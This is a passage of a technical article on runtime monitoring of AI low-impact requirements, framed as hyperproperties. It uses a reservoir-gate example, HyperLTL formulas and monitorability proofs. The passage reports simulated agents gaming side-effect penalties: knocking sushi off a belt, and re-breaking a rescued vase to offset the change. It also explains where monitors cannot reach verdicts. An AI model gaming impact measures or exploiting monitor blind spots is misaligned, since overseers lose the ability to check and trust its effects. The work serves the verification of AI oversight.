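# Runtime monitoring of low-impact requirements when the baseline run is never observed

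## Runs, requirements that compare runs, and what a deployed monitor records

A low-impact requirement limits how much an AI system may change the world by acting. Checking it requires comparing the actual course of events with the one that would have occurred if the system had not acted. Runtime monitoring checks a system against a requirement while the system operates, using a record of what happens. Low-impact requirements are hard to monitor this way because the record of a deployed system contains only the actual course of events.

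Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir. For 24 hours it may move the gate, as long as the water level downstream stays within 10 cm of what it would have been with the gate at its standard setting. The log shows that the level fell from 200 cm to 182 cm over the day. If the day was dry and the level would have fallen to 185 cm anyway, the final difference is 3 cm, which is within the limit. If the level would have stayed at 200 cm under the standard setting, the difference is 18 cm and the system broke the condition. The log is the same in both cases. It can't include the level under the standard setting, because the gate was not kept at that setting that day.

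### Why a specification would contain such a clause

A limit on departure from the normal course gives some protection even to things that nobody thought to name. The obvious alternative is to list the harms. An operator could forbid the system to flood the town or to let the water sink below the waterworks intake, and both rules would be easy to check against the log. But the list might omit the gravel bank where trout spawn, which dries out below 190 cm.

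*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presents the same reasoning in general form. Side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for most of them), so a designer might penalise change to the environment in general, or give the system a limited budget of impact. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) expresses the larger hope that low impact would make many otherwise unsafe goals safe, even for a very powerful AI. Designers still have to choose a baseline against which to measure impact. One candidate is the "inaction baseline" of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a world in which the system does nothing.

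A low-impact clause fits naturally into guaranteed safe AI, the approach proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The approach combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world), a safety specification (a description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Possible specifications include "conservative" ones, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as a requirement that the system have no incentive to influence any part of the external world. A low-impact clause is milder because it allows influence up to a stated amount. Its purpose is to cover harms that the rest of the specification does not name. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists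 world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, and one use of such models would be to reason precisely about an AI system's potential impacts.

### Runs, trace properties and hyperproperties

A run is the sequence of states and events in one execution. For the reservoir, a state can consist of the time, the gate's position, the inflow and the downstream level, and the log is the run so far. Much of the literature uses "trace" instead of "run". A recorded run is finite, but a completed run is infinite even if the system halts. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats a halted program as repeating its last state forever.

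A low-impact requirement compares two runs. The action run is what happens when the AI system acts. The baseline run is what would have happened in the same outside conditions under a stated default. In this example, the default is the standard gate setting, and the outside conditions are the rain and inflow.

Some requirements apply to each run separately. For example, whether a run meets the requirement "The level never falls below 150 cm" depends only on that run. Such a requirement is called a trace property. Formally, it is the set of permitted runs, and a system meets it when all the system's runs are in the set. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a security rule that forbids a program to write to the network after reading from a file.

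Other requirements apply to runs taken together. Suppose a service must answer requests in less than a second on average. If the average must be below a second in each run, this is again a trace property. If the average is over all runs, a run with a single three-second reply may be acceptable, provided the other runs are quick. For example, nine other runs with one half-second reply each bring the average down to 0.75 seconds. Judging the slow run therefore requires knowing the other nine. Clarkson and Schneider call this type of requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, where each inner set is the complete behaviour of one permitted system.

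The condition on the reservoir is also a hyperproperty, since whether a reading of 182 cm is harmless or a breach depends on a different run. It has two well-studied relatives. The first is noninterference, a security policy formulated by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, which requires that the actions of high-clearance users make no difference to what low-clearance users observe. If the AI system replaces the high-clearance users and the rest of the world replaces the low-clearance users, the policy becomes a low-impact requirement with a tolerance of zero. The second is robustness in the engineering sense, which Finkbeiner (2023) also counts among the hyperproperties in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*. Unlike noninterference, robustness allows a system to deviate from its expected trajectory when disturbances enter, but not strongly.

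### Hypersafety and hyperliveness

How much a finite record can show depends on the kind of requirement. Trace properties have long been divided into safety and liveness properties. A safety property forbids a bad event that is detectable in finite time and that no later event can repair, such as the network write after the file read. A liveness property requires a good event that remains possible whatever has happened so far, such as an eventual reply to every request.

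Clarkson and Schneider extend this to hyperproperties by letting the bad thing be a finite set of finite runs. A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every system that violates it has such a set among the beginnings of its runs, and every other system that has runs with those beginnings also violates it, however those runs continue and whatever other runs the system has. If k runs are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is k-safety, so ordinary safety is 1-safety.

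The standard example of 2-safety is observational determinism, which requires runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives a one-line program that violates it by copying a secret value into a public variable. If the program runs twice with the same public input, once with the secret at 0 and once with it at 1, the public output is 0 the first time and 1 the second. Neither run alone reveals the leak, but the two together prove it, regardless of what happens in other runs.

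Some requirements need larger values of k. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never reveal all k shares across its runs. Showing a breach may take k runs, because each run may reveal only one share. A single rule that covers every k is still hypersafety, but no fixed number of runs is enough to show all its breaches.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that, for a fixed k, a k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of k copies of the original running side by side. With two copies, each entry in the combined run is a pair of states, and the comparison between runs becomes a condition on one sequence of pairs. For the reservoir, each pair would be the water level with the AI system acting and the water level under the standard setting, but the log contains only the first.

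A hyperproperty is a hyperliveness requirement if every finite set of finite runs can be extended to satisfy it, where extending the set may mean lengthening its runs, adding new ones, or both. An example is the requirement that the average response time over all runs be below a second. However slow the replies have been so far, one more run with enough quick replies brings the average below a second, so no finite record can refute the requirement. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety requirement and a hyperliveness requirement, so a finite record may be able to refute only part of a single clause in a specification.

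The logic HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in the 2014 paper, makes it easier to see which kind one is dealing with. Its formulas give names such as π and π′ to runs and put a quantifier in front of each name. The quantifier ∀π means "for all runs π", and ∃π means "there exists a run π". The letter G, for "globally", means "always", that is, at every moment from the start onwards, with all the named runs read at the same moment. With the details in words, observational determinism becomes:

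∀π ∀π′: if π and π′ have the same public inputs, then G (π and π′ have the same public outputs).

A variant of noninterference called noninference has a different shape:

∀π ∃π′: G (π′ has a dummy value in place of every secret input, and π′ agrees with π on everything public).

Two recorded runs can refute the first formula. The second requires every run to have a partner, and a record with a missing partner doesn't refute it, because the partner may be a run that nobody has recorded yet. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore class the first as a safety hyperproperty and the second as a liveness hyperproperty. If a system loses some of its runs, a hypersafety requirement that held before still holds, but a requirement with "there exists" in it may fail, because a lost run may have been the only partner of a run that remains.

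### The monitor and its three verdicts

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a run as it unfolds and gives a verdict after each step. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts it with model checking, which uses a model to prove, before the system operates, that all the system's runs meet the requirement. A monitor can work without a model of the system, but its verdicts can be uncertain because it has only a finite beginning of the run to read at any moment.

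For this reason the monitor has three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated and no verdict. "Satisfied" is correct only if every continuation compatible with the record so far meets the requirement, and "violated" only if every such continuation breaks it. In all other cases the monitor gives no verdict, which Bollig writes as a question mark. Bollig proves that these conditions make the first two verdicts permanent. Later entries can rule out continuations but cannot add new ones, so a verdict that held for every continuation still holds.

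The rule that the downstream level must not fall below 150 cm during the 24 hours illustrates all three verdicts. At noon, with the level at 190 cm, the monitor has no verdict, because the level may still drop in the afternoon. A reading of 149 cm would make the verdict violated, even if the level rose back to 200 cm in the evening. If the lowest reading over the full 24 hours is 182 cm, the verdict is satisfied. The log contains everything the monitor needs to check this rule. Fischer (2025) points out in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that many requirements without a deadline, such as the requirement that every request eventually receives a reply, leave a monitor without a verdict forever. The theory of monitorability identifies which requirements avoid this problem.

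A monitor for a hyperproperty needs more input. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) defines that input as a finite set of finite runs. The verdicts keep their strict meaning, except that "every continuation" now includes additional runs. The paper's example is a confidentiality policy that requires a certain event to occur at the same steps in every run. Suppose the event occurs at steps 1 and 4 in one run of five steps, and at steps 1, 2 and 5 in another. The two runs differ at steps 2, 4 and 5, so a monitor that has both can report a violation. It can never report that the system satisfies the policy, because it cannot establish that it has received every run.

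All of this assumes that the monitor receives the runs. Finkbeiner describes two arrangements. In the parallel one, a fixed number of runs arrive together, one step of each at a time, as when a secure system executes several copies of a program with different secret inputs. In the sequential one, runs arrive one after another, with no limit on their number, as with successive sessions of the same service. Clarkson and Schneider similarly base their definition of hypersafety on an observer who watches the system from outside and may reset it at any time to start a new run.

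These arrangements work well for a program on a test bench, but not for the reservoir. There is no second valley where the same rain falls while the gate stays at its standard setting, and nobody can return the river to its morning state and rerun the day. The operator could leave the gate at the standard setting tomorrow and record a run of the same river, but it would have tomorrow's inflow, so it would not be today's baseline run. The monitor at the gate therefore receives only the action run, one entry at a time, from 200 cm in the first entry to 182 cm in the last.

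## How a low-impact requirement is written as a relation between two runs

One low-impact requirement is that the river stay within 10 cm of its level under the standard gate setting. To write it as a formula, a designer has to choose a baseline, a matching condition, a distance measure and quantifiers. The baseline specifies what the system would have done instead of acting as it did. The matching condition picks out the baseline runs with the same outside conditions. The distance measure gives the number that must not exceed the tolerance ε, here 10 cm. The quantifiers specify whether the action run must be close to every matching baseline run or only to one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) instead divides the subject into a baseline, an impact measure and a world model that predicts the effects of actions. The matching condition and the quantifiers come from the theory of hyperproperties,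 and they determine whether a finite record can ever refute the requirement.

### Baselines and the behaviour they reward

Researchers studying side effects mainly use three baselines to train agents. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a penalty β · d(s, s′), where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and β is the weight of the penalty. A monitor instead checks whether this distance is within a limit ε, so the requirement is d(s, s′) ≤ ε.

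The easiest baseline to obtain is the starting state. The log already contains it, in the first entry, so the requirement refers to a single run:

G (the level is within 10 cm of the level in the first entry).

This is a trace property, specifically a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation at the first reading below 190 cm, without a second run or a model. But the rule ignores causes. On the dry day when the level would have fallen to 185 cm anyway, leaving the gate at its standard setting also breaks the rule, and the system can comply only by releasing stored water to make up for the drought.

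*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* calls this incentive interference and demonstrates it in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three distance measures led the agent to knock the dish off, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. The third didn't, but only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.

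Under the inaction baseline, s′ is the state the world would be in now if the system had done nothing since the start. The drought then lowers both the actual and the baseline level, so it cancels out of the comparison. But the monitor now needs to know how the river would have behaved since the start under the standard setting, and this unobserved history gets longer with every log entry. Definitions of inaction also vary. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* uses a world in which nobody ever switches the system on, while later work mostly assumes a system that is on and always chooses a do-nothing action. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that these can differ, because a system's presence alone may affect its surroundings.

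The inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* calls offsetting. A vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline run nobody takes it off, so it breaks. After that, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step, so the agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Several penalties produced this behaviour in the simulation. Measures that count only irreversible losses did not, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. A hard limit is harsher than a penalty here, because if an intact vase and a broken one differ by more than ε, every run in which the vase survives violates the requirement.

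Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. It should undo that action by closing the door, because the wind may knock over a vase inside. They distinguish undoing a means to the task, such as the open door, from undoing the result the task was for, such as the rescued vase. The baselines they review either allow both kinds of offsetting or prevent both. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. They suggest inaction over a limited window as a possible compromise.

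The last-step baseline, which the literature calls "stepwise inaction", changes only the most recent action. Here s′ is the state that would now hold if the system had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing. The log contains the previous state, so the monitor only has to predict one step ahead. Taking the vase off the belt counts once, when the reward comes. A step later the vase is off the belt in the baseline as well, so putting it back gains nothing, and the simulated agents stopped doing it. But a limit on each step does not limit the total, whereas penalties would at least add up. Twelve gate movements that each lower the river by 4 cm all pass a 10 cm limit, although together they lower it by 48 cm.

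The last-step baseline also misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is intact in both states, and by the time it breaks, the baseline state also has it on the belt, so it breaks there too. A pair of inaction rollouts fixes this. A model simulates what follows from s and from s′ with the system idle, and the measure compares the two rollouts at every later moment, with less weight on distant ones. The vase breaks in only one of them. The gate may also need rollouts, since water released at ten o'clock could take three hours to reach the gauge downstream.

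With rollouts, the monitor lacks both of the runs being compared, instead of only the baseline. The continuation from s describes the river after the system stops acting, but the real system keeps acting, so that run isn't in the log either.

Idle rollouts can also mislead. In the shopping example, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Lindner and colleagues also mention an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, can't prepare its landing. They recommend rollouts under other policies, such as the agent's current one. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It changes only the first action, lets a fixed policy choose all later ones, and compares the result with a reference. The resulting measure is positive for future events that the action makes more likely and negative for events that it suppresses.

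Every baseline except the starting state also depends on the choice of default. Doing nothing isn't always harmless, although *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the usual baseline in this literature as a scenario in which the agent takes no action. A car that stops steering on a winding road crashes, and with a crash as the baseline, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. The reservoir's default is therefore a standard setting rather than an absence of commands. The designer also has to fix the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it afterwards could make a large effect look small. For this reason, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes pricing the side effects of AI agents, makes the default action part of the contract.

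### The distance measure

For the reservoir, the distance is the difference between two readings of one gauge. Research on side effects mostly uses broader measures. Relative reachability, for example, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where S is the set of all states, the sum runs over every state x in S, and R(s; x) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the faster the agent can get from s to x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more. A monitor would find this measure awkward, because even for the recorded state it needs a model of everything that could happen next. Two gauge readings need only a subtraction.

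The "max" in the formula counts only losses, whereas the 10 cm condition treats a rise and a fall alike. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also uses a one-sided comparison, based on a common definition of harm in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. A one-sided clause allows improvements, but someone must specify which changes are improvements.

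Choosing readings also still requires some of the work of listing harms. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that has to limit the mass of its waste, which favours a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a larger amount of harmless oxygen. In the reservoir example, the clause protects the gravel bank where trout spawn without naming it, but only because the bank dries out when the measured level falls. The clause does not protect fish from a change in water temperature.

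### The matching condition

A baseline run matches the action run if it starts from the same state and has the same outside inputs, which for the reservoir are rain and inflow. Without this condition, the formula would compare a dry day under the AI system to a wet day under the standard setting.

A more general way to choose the alternative comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals considers the worlds closest to the actual one among those in which the "if" part is true. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, apply this theory to runs and find two difficulties. Two alternative runs may differ from the actual one in ways that can't be ranked, and there may be an endless chain of ever closer runs with no closest one. A list of outside inputs avoids both difficulties, because a baseline run either agrees with the action run on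 everything in the list or it doesn't.

The list should contain only things that the AI system cannot influence. Suppose it includes how much water the town's waterworks pump from the river, and the waterworks pump less when the level is low. If the AI system lowers the river, the waterworks pump less, and the ordinary baseline run, in which they pump the normal amount, no longer matches the actual run. That baseline run is then excluded from the comparison, even though it would have revealed the impact on the town.

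### Form A: close to every matching baseline run

With these parts in place, a designer can write the requirement in two ways. The stricter version is form A:

For every action run π and every baseline run π′ that start from the same state, the distance between π and π′ is at most ε for as long as their outside inputs have agreed.

Similar formulas appear in research on software doping, which means hidden functions that work against the user's interest. The best-known case is the diesel cars whose emission cleaning worked properly only under official test conditions. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) compares a car's behaviour with agreed standard runs, which serve as baseline runs. It expresses "for as long as" with the weak until operator, W. The formula p W q means that p holds until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. In form A,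 p is "the distance is at most ε" and q is "the outside inputs differ".

Form A is a 2-safety requirement, which means that two finite runs are always enough to show a violation. If a system breaks form A, it has an action run and a baseline run that start in the same state and receive the same outside inputs up to and including some moment k, at which the distance exceeds ε. Any system with runs that match these two up to and including k also breaks form A, whatever happens after k and whatever other runs the system has.

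One run alone cannot show that a system violates form A. An action run with a reading of 182 cm, for example, could come from a system with no baseline runs, which satisfies form A. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) makes the same point about noninterference, which is 2-safety but not 1-safety.

The words "for as long as" are essential to this result. A simpler formula would apply the limit only if the outside inputs agree throughout the two runs. Suppose the level at noon on Monday is 182 cm in the action run and 200 cm in the baseline run, after identical weather. If it then rains on Friday in only one run, the limit in the simpler formula no longer applies to Monday's 18 cm difference. No finite record could refute this formula, because the weather may always differ later. It is a hyperliveness requirement, because any finite set of finite runs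 can be extended to satisfy it by continuing each run with different weather. D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) make the same correction to their own definition in *Is your software on dope?*, arguing that a late difference in inputs cannot justify an early difference in outputs. The clause is needed here because a river receives new inputs all day, whereas observational determinism can omit it when a program reads all its inputs at the start.

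The clause also ends the obligation permanently once the inputs differ, so form A requires nothing more of that pair of runs even if the inputs agree again later. If the inputs are precise rainfall measurements, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to end the obligation. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore set a separate tolerance for the inputs and end the obligation only when the inputs differ by more than that. In another version, the permitted difference in outputs depends on the difference in inputs.

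### Form B: close to some matching baseline run

Form B asks for only one close baseline run:

A low-impact requirement can be written as ∀π ∃π′: if π is an action run, then π′ is a baseline run that starts from the same state, and G (π and π′ have the same outside inputs and the distance between them is at most ε), where G means "at every step".

Form B is a hyperliveness requirement, because we can extend any finite set of finite runs to a set that satisfies it. We continue each run in any way, then add for each action run a baseline run with the same starting state, outside inputs and water levels, so that the distance between the two is zero. The added runs need not be physically possible, because the classification considers every conceivable set of runs. A record in which the level fell by 2 metres doesn't refute form B, since the level might have fallen just as far in some unrecorded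 baseline run.

Form B requires the inputs to agree throughout. If it limited the distance only for as long as the inputs agree, the partner could be a baseline run whose rainfall differs from the first moment, and the distance would never matter. Biewer and colleagues prevent this differently in their closest relative of form B. For every standard run π₁, they require a standard run π₁′ with the same inputs as π₁, whose outputs stay close to those of the run under test for as long as the inputs of π₁′ and the run under test are close. They also prove that if the set of standard runs is finite and known, the requirement reduces to a formula on one run, which a monitor can check against the stored standard runs. This suits an emissions test with a few official driving cycles, but not a river, where each day's weather needs its own baseline run.

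Forms A and B agree if the default and the outside inputs determine exactly one baseline run, and the action run has the same inputs as that baseline run throughout. They can differ when more than one baseline run is possible. Suppose that under the standard gate setting, in the same weather, the level may end the day at 180 cm or 200 cm, depending on how much water farmers take. Form A requires the action run to end within 10 cm of both levels, so it must end at exactly 190 cm. A system that kept the gate at its standard setting all day could therefore violate form A by ending at 200 cm. Form B requires the action run to stay close to only one of the baseline runs throughout the day, so it can end anywhere from 170 cm to 210 cm.

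Finkbeiner and Siber describe a parallel distinction in ordinary language, where "would" statements are about all the closest alternatives and "might" statements are about at least one. Form A means that the level would have been about the same without the system, and form B means that it might have been.

Form A suits a designer who wants two runs to be enough to prove a violation, as long as matching baseline runs differ little among themselves. Form B is better if the default varies widely and the aim is to keep the system from causing anything that couldn't have happened without it. However, form B ignores frequency. If the water level would have fallen to 180 cm on one day in a hundred without the system, form B allows the system to lower it that far every day, and only a requirement on probabilities would forbid that. Form B also allows the system to eliminate outcomes, such as the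 occasional high water that cleans the gravel. D'Argenio and colleagues address this in their setting by also requiring the converse, that every standard output has a close counterpart among the outputs under test.

### Why the formulas need labels

Both forms refer to action runs and baseline runs, so every run needs a label showing which kind it is. For the reservoir, the label could be a field in the first log entry that records whether the AI system or the standard setting controls the gate.

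Without the labels, form A compares any two runs with each other:

For any two runs π and π′ that start from the same state, the distance between them is at most ε for as long as their outside inputs have agreed.

For a deployed system that produces only action runs, a requirement that compares those runs with one another is a kind of robustness requirement, and it can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a controller. A controller that always responds to the same weather by draining the river to 120 cm passes, because its runs agree. A controller that keeps the level within 8 cm of a 200 cm baseline can fail, because one run may be at 192 cm and another at 208 cm, 16 cm apart.

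Without labels, Form B is trivially true. It requires every run to have a partner with the same starting state, the same inputs and a distance of at most ε, and every run is such a partner for itself. The label on π′ is needed to prevent this, because if only π is labelled, as an action run, it can still serve as its own partner. Biewer and colleagues take the same precaution when they define the standard by whole runs rather than by inputs alone. Their formula explicitly requires the matching run to be a standard run, because a run can have the same inputs as a standard run without being one.

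## What hyperproperty monitors can decide when all compared runs are delivered

Suppose for now that a monitor receives baseline runs as easily as action runs. The verdicts it can reach then depend on the requirement's quantifiers and on whether the number of runs is limited. If the number is unlimited, the monitor can refute form A but never confirm it, and it can neither refute nor confirm form B.

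### How the runs arrive

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a parallel model, in which the runs arrive together, from two sequential models. In the unbounded sequential model, another run may always follow. In the bounded sequential model, the number of runs has a limit that the monitor knows in advance.

A designer could set up all three models on a test bench with a simulated valley. For the parallel model, two copies of the simulator receive the same weather, one with the AI system controlling the gate and the other with the gate at its standard setting. Every hour the monitor subtracts one water level from the other and reports a violation the first time the difference exceeds 10 cm. For the sequential model, a single simulator runs one day after another, and a test plan that ends after 20 days gives the bounded version.

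A parallel monitor can report a violation at the step where it happens. A sequential monitor has to wait until the second run of the offending pair reaches that step, which may be months later. If the runs are already complete, the monitor can also read them backwards from the last entry, which Finkbeiner and colleagues find more efficient.

### A monitor for observational determinism

Observational determinism shows how a sequential monitor works. The version for programs that read inputs at every step uses the weak until operator, like form A:

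∀π ∀π′: (π and π′ have the same public outputs) W (π and π′ have different public inputs).

The monitor first translates the part after the quantifiers into a three-state automaton that reads two runs side by side. The automaton starts in "comparing" and stays there as long as the inputs and outputs both agree. If the inputs differ, it moves to "released", because the requirement no longer constrains that pair. If the inputs agree but the outputs differ, it moves to "violated".

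The monitor stores every run and remembers one automaton state for each pair of runs. When a new run starts, the monitor pairs it with every stored run and puts each new pair in the state "comparing". Each new entry then moves these pairs on by one step. Suppose three runs arrive in this order:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | input 0, output 0 | input 1, output 1 | input 1, output 0 |
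| 2 | input 0, output 0 | input 0, output 1 | input 1, output 1 |
| 3 | input 0, output 0 | input 1, output 1 | input 1, output 1 |

Runs 1 and 2 agree at step 1, but their inputs differ at step 2, so the monitor stops comparing them and ignores their different outputs at step 3. It stops comparing runs 2 and 3 at step 2 for the same reason. Runs 1 and 3 have the same inputs throughout, but their outputs at step 3 are 0 and 1, so the monitor reports a violation and gives the two runs as evidence.

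Run 2 is compatible with both other runs, but they are incompatible with each other, so the monitor can't save memory by comparing every new run with a single reference run. That would work for a simpler requirement, such as "all runs have the same outputs whatever their inputs", because two runs whose outputs match the reference also match each other. Finkbeiner and colleagues use an automatic check to find such shortcuts, and they also discard stored runs that have become redundant. In their example, a conference system must show each submitted paper to the programme committee one step later. A run with papers submitted at steps 2 and 3 makes a run with a paper at step 2 alone redundant, because any committee run that passes the comparison with the first also passes with the second.

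The same design works for form A. The automaton moves to "violated" when the distance between the runs exceeds ε while the outside inputs still agree, and the monitor pairs action runs only with baseline runs that start from the same state. With ten runs of each kind, it follows at most 100 of the 190 pairs of different runs.

### Verdicts that no further run can change

Stucki and colleagues call the set of runs that a monitor has at any moment an observation. An observation can grow when its runs get longer or new runs join it. It permanently satisfies a requirement if every set of completed runs that extends it meets the requirement, and permanently violates the requirement if every such set breaks it. These are the conditions for the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated". Runs 1 and 3 in the table permanently violate observational determinism, because neither later entries nor a fourth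 run can undo their difference at step 3.

A requirement is monitorable if every observation can be extended to one that permanently satisfies or permanently violates it. For requirements on a single run, extending an observation means making it longer. "The level never falls below 150 cm" is monitorable because a reading of 149 cm at any time would permanently violate it. "The level keeps returning to 200 cm forever" isn't monitorable because after any finite log the level may keep returning or may stop.

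Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict stays possible. If a system meets form A, for example, no violating pair ever arrives, so a monitor in the unbounded sequential model never gives a verdict.

If each run is complete when it arrives, an observation can grow only by gaining runs. For this setting, *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) uses monotonicity, a condition that is easier to check than monitorability. A requirement is monotone if additional runs can never repair a violation, or if they can never cause one. The paper's monitor rechecks the stored runs after each arrival, and it reports a violation only if additional runs can't repair violations of the requirement. Form A meets this condition. Form B isn't monotone in either direction, because a new baseline run can repair a violation by supplying the missing partner of an old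 action run, and a new action run can cause a violation by having no partner.

Monotonicity is sufficient for monitorability in almost all cases, but it isn't necessary. Beutner and colleagues give a counterexample that, adapted to the reservoir, becomes "form B holds, or some run contains a flood emergency". This requirement is not monotone, because form B can switch between true and false as runs arrive. It is still monitorable, because one run with a flood emergency makes it true whatever runs arrive later. So a formula that mixes "for all" and "there exists" can be monitorable.

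### Why a monitor can refute form A but not confirm it

Form A has two "for all" quantifiers and a condition on the pair of runs. Suppose a monitor has compared a hundred pairs and found every difference below 10 cm. It still cannot report "satisfied", because the next two runs could be an action run at 182 cm and a baseline run at 200 cm in the same weather.

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that no observation can permanently satisfy a requirement that has only "for all" quantifiers, unless the requirement is trivial, meaning that its condition holds for every conceivable pair of runs. If some conceivable pair breaks the condition, adding that pair to any observation produces a set that violates the requirement.

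Form A is monitorable because any observation can be extended with a pair of finite runs that permanently violate it, as form A is a 2-safety requirement. The simpler formula without "for as long as" also has only "for all" quantifiers, but it is not monitorable because no finite record can confirm or refute it. No finite record can confirm form A either.

Requirements with only "there exists" quantifiers behave the opposite way. A monitor can confirm from two runs that "there are an action run and a baseline run that differ by more than 10 cm in the same weather", but it can never refute this claim, because such a pair may still arrive later.

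A bound on the number of runs makes confirmation possible. Suppose the monitor will receive exactly two runs, an action run and a baseline run from the same starting state. If their outside inputs differ before the distance has exceeded 10 cm, the monitor can report that form A is satisfied, because form A places no further requirement on this pair and there will be no other pair to check. It can report the same if both runs end after 24 hours without the distance exceeding 10 cm. If the runs may continue forever in the same weather, the monitor still can't confirm form A, because the distance may exceed 10 cm later.

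With a bound on the number of runs, a monitor can also reach a verdict on form B. Once the last of 20 runs is complete, it checks whether each action run has a close baseline partner, and the result is final. Finkbeiner and colleagues note that the monitor may have to wait until it reaches the bound, although it can sometimes decide earlier. For example, if two completed action runs with different weather both lack a partner and only one more run will arrive, the monitor can already report a violation, because one baseline run can't have the weather of both.

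These verdicts apply only to the runs within the bound. If the operator tests the system for 20 days and then puts it into service, a "satisfied" verdict covers those 20 days but not the first day in service, which is a 21st run. The verdicts establish whether the system meets the requirement only if it produces no more runs.

### When "for all, there exists" leaves a monitor without a verdict

Stucki and colleagues prove exactly when a monitor with no bound on the number of runs can decide a formula like form B. Their theorem covers requirements of this shape:

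∀π ∃π′: G F(π, π′),

where F is a condition that compares only the current entries of the two runs. Two properties of F determine the answer.

F is reflexive if every possible entry satisfies it when compared with itself. "The levels are within 10 cm of each other" is reflexive, and "the levels are different" is non-reflexive.

F is serial if every possible entry can be paired with some entry so that the pair satisfies F. "The levels are different" is serial, since for every level there is a different one. "The level in π′ is higher than in π" isn't serial if the gauge ends at 300 cm, because no reading is higher than 300 cm.

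By the theorem, the requirement is non-monitorable if and only if F is non-reflexive and serial.

First suppose that F is non-reflexive and serial. Every observation can be extended to the set of all conceivable infinite runs, and this set satisfies the requirement. Because F is serial, each entry of any run π in the set has a matching entry, and these matching entries in order form another conceivable run. That run is in the set and is the partner of π.

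The same observation also has an extension that violates the requirement:

1. If the observation is empty, add a run. Then lengthen the shorter runs until all have the same number of entries, n.
2. Because F is non-reflexive, there is an entry v that fails F when compared with itself. Write v as entry n + 1 of every run.
3. Continue every run in any way, without adding runs that lack v at entry n + 1.

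Whichever partner we now choose for a run, both runs have v at entry n + 1, so F fails there and the requirement is violated. Since every observation has one extension that satisfies the requirement and another that violates it, no observation permanently satisfies or violates it.

For the other direction, suppose that F is reflexive or not serial. If F is reflexive, every run can be its own partner, so the requirement holds for every set of runs and the monitor can report "satisfied" from the start. If F is not serial, some entry v has no match. We can extend any observation by appending v to one of its runs (after adding a run if it has none). No partner can ever match that run, so the extended observation permanently violates the requirement. Either way the requirement is monitorable, which completes the proof.

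In the monitorable cases, the monitor hardly needs to compare runs. If F is reflexive, the requirement is trivial, and if F is non-serial, a single run can refute it. In the 300 cm gauge example, one reading of 300 cm refutes the requirement that every run have a partner whose readings are always higher, because the gauge cannot read above 300 cm.

Testing whether an arbitrary formula is monitorable is harder than testing F for these two properties. Finkbeiner and colleagues classify the problem as PSPACE-complete for formulas whose quantifiers are all of one kind, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Beutner and colleagues point out that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case for formulas that mix the two kinds. Even for temporal formulas on a single run, the bounds that Bollig reports leave a gap, since the problem is PSPACE-hard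 but the upper bound is exponential memory.

### Applying the theorem to form B

Stucki and colleagues do not discuss low-impact requirements, but their theorem applies to form B after a small change of notation. F can compare only current entries, whereas form B also refers to the label and the starting state, which so far appear only in the first entry. The log can repeat both in every entry. F then becomes:

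If the entry in π has the action label, the entry in π′ has the baseline label, the same recorded starting state, the same outside inputs and a level that differs by at most ε.

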